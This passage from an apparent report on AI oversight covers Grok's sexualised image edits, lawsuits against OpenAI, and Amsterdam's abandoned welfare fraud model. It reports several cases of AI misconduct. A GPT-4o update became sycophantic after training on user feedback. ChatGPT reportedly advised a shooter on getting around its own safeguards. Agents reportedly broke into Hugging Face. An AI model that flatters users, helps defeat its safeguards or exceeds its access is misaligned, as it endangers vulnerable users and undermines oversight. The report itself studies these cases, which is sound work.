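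Testing for sexualised images of children is harder. They made up about 0.5% of the sample, so a tester making random requests would need to make about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A deliberate attempt would take far fewer requests, but possessing such an image is a crime in Britain even if it is artificial. An evaluator without a legal exemption would risk prosecution. Tests with pictures of consenting adults would avoid this risk and still show that the safeguards were weak.

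A test result may not have stopped the release. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that Grok lacked guardrails "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If that is right, the company had little interest in an evaluator's warning, and only someone with the power to delay the launch could have prevented the harm.

In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would examine X and Grok over two months using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Reuters had already tested Grok in much the same way, and it needed no legal power to do so because anyone can use Grok.

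### Why this harm drew attention

People needed no expertise to understand what Grok had done, because they could see the original photo and the altered one. The victims were identifiable people who could speak for themselves, and some were famous. Engadget's list includes Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Holyrood reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the use of Grok to make such images "disgusting" in Parliament. Few people were willing to defend sexualised pictures of children, which Vergnolle notes are the most clearly illegal kind of content.

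Similar abuse elsewhere received much less attention. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such sites, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, but the connection was often indirect. Twenty-two members had a page that put their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. For some others, only a search result remained, and there may never have been an image.

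Shultz and colleagues find that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore, while Europe's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Victims also have to find the images and report them. Marsh, of the research group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that even on X the problem went well beyond Grok. Marsh describes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and writes that X blocked the group's research into such material.

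Public attention therefore depends on how easily people can see a harm as well as on how bad it is. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program has no picture to show a journalist. The omnibus added a ban on nudification but postponed the duties for hiring software. Late technical standards explain much of that delay, so a lack of publicity can't be the whole reason. But harms that victims can't recognise still call for police-patrol oversight.

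### Free expression and overbroad bans

Blocking a whole platform would silence much lawful speech. Ofcom cites this as a reason for rarely requesting blocks, and the law makes them hard to obtain. Advocates of faster action can reply that a regulator could suspend one feature and leave the rest of the service running. X could have switched off image editing on January 5 without deleting anyone's posts. Griffiths accepts that an interim power would need limits and safeguards, because Ofcom would use it before proving that a company had broken the law.

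The European ban doesn't cover sexual images of invented adults, images that aren't realistic, or images of people who have given explicit consent. The greater danger to lawful expression is that companies will block more than the ban requires. A program can't easily verify that the woman in a photo agreed to the edit, and a developer facing a fine of 7% of turnover may block swimwear, medical pictures and political satire to be safe. X's rule of January 14 already stops an adult from making a revealing edit of her own photo. For most people that is a small loss compared with what the victims suffered, but an artist or a satirist may disagree.

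Vergnolle makes a different objection, that Europe might do better to enforce its existing rules than to add new ones. The Commission has had the Grok case since January, and a second law will not help if officials don't use it. But the Digital Services Act puts its strongest duties on a few huge platforms, while the ban applies to nudification sites of any size. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen argues that removing images after the harm "is not nearly enough".

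Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot stop them. Holding developers responsible for every altered copy could drive useful free software off the European market. But if the law ignored altered copies, the makers of nudification apps could turn to open-weight models. The Commission will have to specify in its guidelines how much protection is adequate for a model that anyone can modify.

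## Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

Conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are normally private, unlike the images Grok posted publicly. If a conversation contributes to a death, the victim's relatives may be the only outsiders who learn of it. They can sue OpenAI, and liability is the part of legal regulation that victims start themselves. Lawsuits are slow. By contrast, four months before the best-known of these suits, ChatGPT's users helped get a faulty update withdrawn within days without going to court.

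### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

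Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage. The results were good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal it, because people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, and the trial relied on much the same feedback that had made the model sycophantic.

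Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) welcomed the company's longer explanation, having found the first "relatively thin".

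Public scrutiny worked quickly here because many people encountered the same fault at the same time. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but plaintiffs would later blame that version for deaths. A harm that builds up over months in one person's conversations is not visible to the public in the same way.

### From one family to nine states

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

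Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of both teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 California suits and recommended preparing them for trial in San Francisco (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the 12, and five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). The group later grew to 19 suits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

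On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, nine of them against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Their main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, above all to children. They also object to the collection of children's data and cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint has a separate count on how the company tests such agents.

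Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took legal action against Meta in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued OpenAI in September.

The claims in these lawsuits are all allegations. The rulings known by early December 2026 deal with procedure, temporary protection and secrecy, and none decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April, for example, a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself pursue its case alongside a related one in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge decided whether the federal case should wait, not who was to blame.

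### What a plaintiff must prove

The plaintiffs are applying old legal doctrines to a new kind of product. The table gives simplified versions of the four main doctrines and shows how Florida uses each. The details vary by state.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and the defect caused the harm | Users don't expect a chatbot to offer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and a safer design was feasible |
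| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn of it adequately, and this caused the harm | OpenAI never warned users of such suggestions, or of addiction among teenagers |
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care and broke it, and this caused foreseeable harm | OpenAI did not test ChatGPT's safety adequately |
| Deceptive practices | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that consumer's detriment | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it often gave dangerous information |

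A plaintiff who brings a design claim does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, since a product can be defective even if its maker took care. A deception claim suits the states because they do not have to connect a particular conversation with a particular death. They have to show that the company's assurances were likely to mislead. To obtain a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must also show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

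Product law developed around physical goods, so a software company can argue that it doesn't apply to software. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes recent decisions in which courts avoided this argument. They asked whether a particular feature works like something the law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard, rather than whether software in general is a product. ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about users and which OpenAI switched on by default, would be an obvious feature to assess this way.

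Under these doctrines, courts define the standard precisely only after the harm. In 2024, no statute specified how often OpenAI's chatbot could agree with a user in distress. A jury may have to decide what an ordinary consumer expects from a technology that hardly anyone had used five years earlier. This lets courts deal with harms no legislature foresaw, but companies learn the rule late, and nine state courts could each set a different one.

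### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI first disputes causation. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI relied on the facts that Adam had told the chatbot of risk factors going back several years and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

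The first point is serious because ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and a death after long conversations doesn't prove that the conversations caused it. But a user's existing vulnerability doesn't rule out OpenAI's responsibility. Florida, for example, alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for other causes. The 100 warnings can support either side, since they show that a safeguard was working but also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued.

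OpenAI also argues, in cases where a user attacked someone else, that it could not have foreseen the crime. It is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

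The free-speech argument has some merit beyond OpenAI's interests. If any conversation about suicide could lead to ruinous damages, a developer might make its chatbot end all such conversations, including those that help someone through a crisis. A duty to warn would also require the company to monitor its users closely. Design claims partly avoid the free-speech problem, because a plaintiff can challenge a missing age check or a memory setting without asking the court to punish the expression of an idea.

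### Paying for harm, or for the risk of it

The threat of damages can change a company's conduct before it loses a case. Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If every victim sued and won, the company would save money by installing it. If only a tenth of the harm led to successful claims, the company would expect to pay $10 million and would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Punitive damages, which Florida is seeking, can restore the incentive to install it by making the company pay more than the victim's loss. If the court awarded ten times the loss, the expected payment would return to $100 million.

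State penalties put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court found one wilful violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, but nobody knows how a court would count violations. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and a company about to sell shares may prefer to pay a known sum.

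A few verdicts can determine how much companies pay to settle thousands of claims that never reach a jury, as recent cases against social media companies suggest. In March 2026, these companies lost cases in New Mexico and California over harm to minors (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). By the time the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

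Liability insurance can weaken this incentive to be careful if the insurer pays the damages whatever the company does. It can strengthen the incentive if the premium depends on the risk, because the insurer then has to find out how the company tests its models, and it can demand an audit or refuse to cover a feature. Such an insurer loses money when it judges the risk too leniently, so it has a better motive than an auditor who hopes the developer will hire it again. But insurers base premiums largely on past claims, and courts have yet to set damages for a death that followed conversations with a chatbot.

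### Getting at the records

A lawsuit also lets the victims get evidence from inside the company. In discovery, the stage before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. METR, by contrast, saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it. Chambers warns that even defendants who win may first face "expansive discovery" into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. In the coordinated California cases, such records could show whether OpenAI's staff really did warn against releasing GPT-4o.

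State attorneys general can demand records before they sue. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, eWeek reported. The subpoena covers sycophancy, how the company keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

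Evidence from one case can also be used in another. In May, during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read his diary to the jury. Less than a month later, the Florida Attorney General quoted from it to show that OpenAI's executives had been planning to make a profit as early as 2017. The quoted lines are about money and do not mention ChatGPT's safety, but they would probably have stayed private without Musk's suit.

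Much of what lawyers obtain in discovery never reaches the public, because judges often let companies keep it confidential. On December 3, 2026, however, a U.S. judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, in lawsuits over his attack in February at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, brought by victims, their families and the provincial government (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had given no compelling reason for secrecy, and set the release for December 8 (Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026)). Advice about weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had asked.

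Corley thought a blanket seal especially inappropriate because the press had already made many of the messages public. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the killer on getting around its own safeguards. The court's order will let readers check the journalists' reporting against the record.

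Discovery can also discourage companies from being open. OpenAI published candid accounts of the sycophantic update and the Hugging Face break-in, and the states are already using its account of the break-in against it. Its lawyers may well advise it to write less about future incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes before the Raines sued. In May 2025 it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. On August 26, the day the Raines sued, it published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It added parental controls at the end of September. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter guardrails.

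The dates suggest that the lawsuits had some effect, but not how much. OpenAI probably began work on its August plans before the family sued, since it could hardly have drawn them up in a day, but it may have hurried the announcement because of the lawsuit. Other pressure soon followed. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and a bill to ban AI companions for minors reached the Senate in October, as Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. ChatGPT for Teens appeared two months after the 42-state subpoena and in the same month as Meta's settlement. If OpenAI's internal messages come out in discovery, they may show which of these pressures influenced it most.

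### Harms that liability handles badly

Courts usually act only after someone has been hurt, but there are exceptions. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT was feeding her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that she was in immediate danger. Within days of her suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She could ask for that order because she knew who threatened her and how. A parent who doesn't know what a child is discussing with a chatbot can't ask for one.

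Florida alleges that ChatGPT weakens its users' ability to think. Even if that is true, hardly any user could prove a personal loss large enough to justify the expense of a suit, so claims like this depend on class actions or on a state willing to sue.

Settlements can keep the facts of a case from the public. A family may need the money and want to avoid a trial, and the company may offer more in return for silence. Both can benefit while other users learn nothing about the fault and no court rules on whether the design was defective. Having states in the litigation helps partly because they usually publish their settlements and can insist on changes to the product.

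No company could pay for the largest possible harms. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. If one of its models contributed to a disaster that cost $10 trillion, selling the whole company at that price would pay for less than a tenth of the damage. Once the possible loss exceeds the company's value, a larger one does not add to the deterrent. Requiring insurance would raise this limit somewhat, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss.

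## Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's city government abandoned an AI system after a short trial, before putting it into full use, whereas most of the people suing OpenAI went to court after a death or an injury. The system, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), selected welfare applications for investigation. The city was both its developer and its deployer.

The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city has also published its own account and many of its documents.

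### Why Dutch cities were cautious

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law journal article, describes the benefits agency's risk model, which the consulting firm Deloitte had developed. The model could select people by nationality. The officials who checked high-scoring claims did not know why the model had picked those claims, and some later said they may have searched harder for evidence that confirmed the score.

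In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national profiling system for detecting fraud. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Çapkurt, the legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, or explain how the risk model worked. The government also did not tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves.

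Rotterdam had similar problems with a fraud model it built with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. Rotterdam eventually suspended it. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk.

### What the model predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and can refer a suspicious one for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong.

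The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to open fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode, although they knew that other facts might correlate with them. They also chose a type of model that let staff see how each fact had affected the score.

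The training data had two weaknesses. First, past investigations reflected caseworkers' suspicions, so if caseworkers had treated one group unfairly, the model could learn to do the same. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, pointed to this danger. Second, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the journalists' methods, states that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people.

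### Approval from experts, objections from recipients

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, the firm behind the childcare model. All three approved. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three concerns: variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and it was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of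 fraudulent applications at about 3%.

The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because its members feared another scandal.

### How the bias changed

Before the pilot, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The team also measured caseworkers' bias, which cities rarely do before introducing such a system.

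| Stage | Nationality: who was wrongly flagged more often | Sex: who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

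To correct the first model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

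Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

The live pilot ran between April and August 2023. Smart Check screened 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%, according to Çapkurt. Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide whether a flagged application needed an investigator. The city had told applicants that it was using the algorithm. They could opt out, but nobody did.

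The sources disagree about the pilot's results. Lighthouse Reports found that the model, Smart Check, mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The model's measured performance may also depend on whether one counts its flags or the investigations left after staff went through the checklist.

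The journalists also say that bias reappeared in the opposite direction, while the city calls its analysis of bias inconclusive. The pilot's small size may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22% would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20. The city could not show whether the model treated women fairly. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have given a clearer answer but also exposed more applicants to mistaken investigations.

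### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

All the figures in the table use one definition of fairness, which the city chose from several. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for welfare, and that 10 applications from group A and 20 from group B contain serious errors. A model flags 20 applications from each group, so New York's impact ratio, which compares selection rates, would be a perfect 1.00. But if 12 of the flags in group A and only 4 in group B are wrong, people in group A are three times as likely to face a pointless investigation.

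The city could equalise the burden of mistakes by adjusting the model until it wrongly flagged 8 people in each group. It might then flag 15 people in group A and 25 in group B, so the rates of being flagged would differ. The share of flags that were wrong would also differ, at 8 of 15 in group A (53%) and 8 of 25 in group B (32%).

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But if a flag should be equally reliable for everyone, the same model was unfair to Dutch applicants, because it was wrong about 39.6% of those it flagged, compared with 33.3% of flagged non-Dutch applicants.

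Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Even so, equal results on some measures can hide a gap on another. In the example above, a model could flag 15 people in each group, 7 of them wrongly. The groups would then have the same share of people flagged, the same share wrongly flagged and equally reliable flags. But the model would catch 8 of the 10 faulty applications in group A and only 8 of the 20 in group B. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters most, because a bias test cannot determine that.

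### Who stopped it

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown a need for the project great enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The council agreed on April 17, 2024, after a technical briefing on the results.

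Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much is acceptable. If the city applied Groot Wassink's standard to future systems, it could not approve any of them, and it could not use caseworkers either. Groot Wassink later gave a more political explanation, saying that he would have found a biased pilot "very difficult to justify" and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is an example of the law of anticipated reactions that McCubbins described, except that Groot Wassink anticipated the reactions of voters and opponents rather than those of a court.

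The law alone would probably not have stopped Smart Check. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on profiling, but Çapkurt thinks this restriction did not apply, because staff used their own judgement on each flagged application. It is less clear whether the system complied with the human rights convention. The published documents do not show whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them.

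### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, the controls worked. The city tested its model, measured the bias, tried to correct it, checked the corrected model on live applications and stopped when the results were disappointing. The system processed fewer than 1,600 applications, whereas the childcare benefits scandal lasted years. The tests also gave the city evidence that discussion could not have produced, including evidence of bias among its own caseworkers.

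The other reading is that the city spent four years and about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system that the people it would affect had already rejected. The Participation Council predicted bias, but it also objected to profiling every applicant to catch a few, and no bias test could resolve that objection. De Zwart said the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea.

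The favourable reading is right that the city's safeguards worked as tests. They could stop an inaccurate or biased model, but they had no way of stopping an accurate one that the public considered illegitimate. If the corrected model had treated every group equally in the pilot, the city would presumably have kept using it, even though the council's objection to profiling would have been just as strong as in March 2022.

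The council's position also had a weakness, because rejecting the model left applicants with caseworkers who made biased mistakes too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to them was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, replied that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, heavy paperwork and its distrust of recipients, none of which a better screening model would have changed.

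### What the public can decide

Experts can estimate how often a model makes mistakes and whom those mistakes affect, but they have no special authority to decide how many mistaken home visits are acceptable to prevent one wrongful payment, or whether the state should score welfare applicants at all. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows the term "subpolitics" for the way specialist groups settle such questions among themselves, using their own methods and standards of evidence. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that the public should decide both whether to use AI in a given area and how to make it safe. For government systems, this requires at least transparency, a basis in valid law and supervision by an authority independent of the executive.

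Amsterdam did well on transparency. Its public Algorithm Register described Smart Check's purpose, data and human checks in an entry called *Researchworthiness*. But the Participation Council could only advise, and the project continued for 20 months after the council objected. Elected members had little more influence beforehand. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in March 2023, after staff had worked on it for years, and felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

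Open Research Amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role", and the council got variables removed. But the participation was limited to design, because officials kept the decision to build the system. Better design may not satisfy people who object to the whole idea. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that, in a study of benefit recipients, measures such as a right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change the recipients' basic rejection of it.

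Giving recipients a veto would also cause problems. They bear most of the risk, but taxpayers and people who may need welfare later also have an interest, and 15 advisers do not represent everyone. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that it is hard to define who is affected and that public deliberation is expensive. Governments also use too much AI for citizens to debate every case. US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A city could require a binding vote of its elected council only for systems that single out individuals for investigation, before paying anyone to build them. Those affected would then be advising councillors who could reject the system.

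The Dutch parliament has had trouble getting even the information it would need for such decisions. Çapkurt writes that parliament asked the national government to publish all its profiling algorithms. The cabinet declined, relying on advice from the data protection authority that profiling can fall outside the legal restriction if it meets five conditions. But checking whether a particular system meets them requires knowing how officials use its scores.

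### Would a company have opened its files?

Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, and the city complied at once. The journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam had built Smart Check with its own staff, owned it, and was proud of its work on fairness.

Even so, privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Their position was therefore similar to METR's at OpenAI, though nobody could edit the journalists' conclusions.

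A private developer would probably have disclosed less than Amsterdam did. Public records laws generally bind governments, and a supplier can invoke trade secrets or its contract. When researchers asked NNIT, a company involved in Denmark's welfare algorithms, about its agreements with the authorities, it cited confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But journalists eventually examined the inner workings of Rotterdam's model, even though Accenture had helped build it. A city that wants this kind of scrutiny can require it in the contract, before it depends on the supplier.

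Many public bodies still don't know enough about the algorithms they buy. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), a report for local officials, called purchased algorithms a blind spot. It also reported that the government's framework for using algorithms was often unknown or too complex, and that entries in the public register were incomplete.

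### What Amsterdam has done since

Caseworkers took over the screening again. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam concedes that it cannot prevent bias, because everyone has some. The city planned a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff make on suspicion. Random checks show how often people make errors when nobody has suspected them. Without random checks, a group that caseworkers investigate more often will seem to make more errors, and a model trained on those investigations will reproduce that pattern. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

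Amsterdam has since abolished the Participation Council. The city's executive proposed this on December 12, 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024)). The two decisions may be unrelated. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) bar former members from the new advisory council, so it started without anyone who had argued over Smart Check. An October 2025 amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), reserves at least six of the advisory council's maximum of twelve seats for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations.

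Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city does use an algorithm to help people on low incomes get relief from local taxes. Since July 2025, the software has picked out requests that qualify, and an official makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry. De Zwart had suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. The tax tool can't do that because it only covers people who have already asked for help.

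## How the three kinds of control combine

In Amsterdam, city staff tested their own welfare model, and an elected alderman judged the results and stopped the project. In the other seven cases, the work was divided differently, and some of it was not done. In the table, "law" means legal regulation, "evaluators" means professional evaluation and "public" means public scrutiny.

| Case | Who set the standard | Who found the facts | Who judged them | Who compelled a change | Time taken |
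|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring software | Law, without a pass mark | Evaluators (the ratios) and public (the missing audits) | Nobody for the ratios; the state Comptroller for the city's enforcement | Nobody so far | 29 months from first enforcement to the Comptroller's audit |
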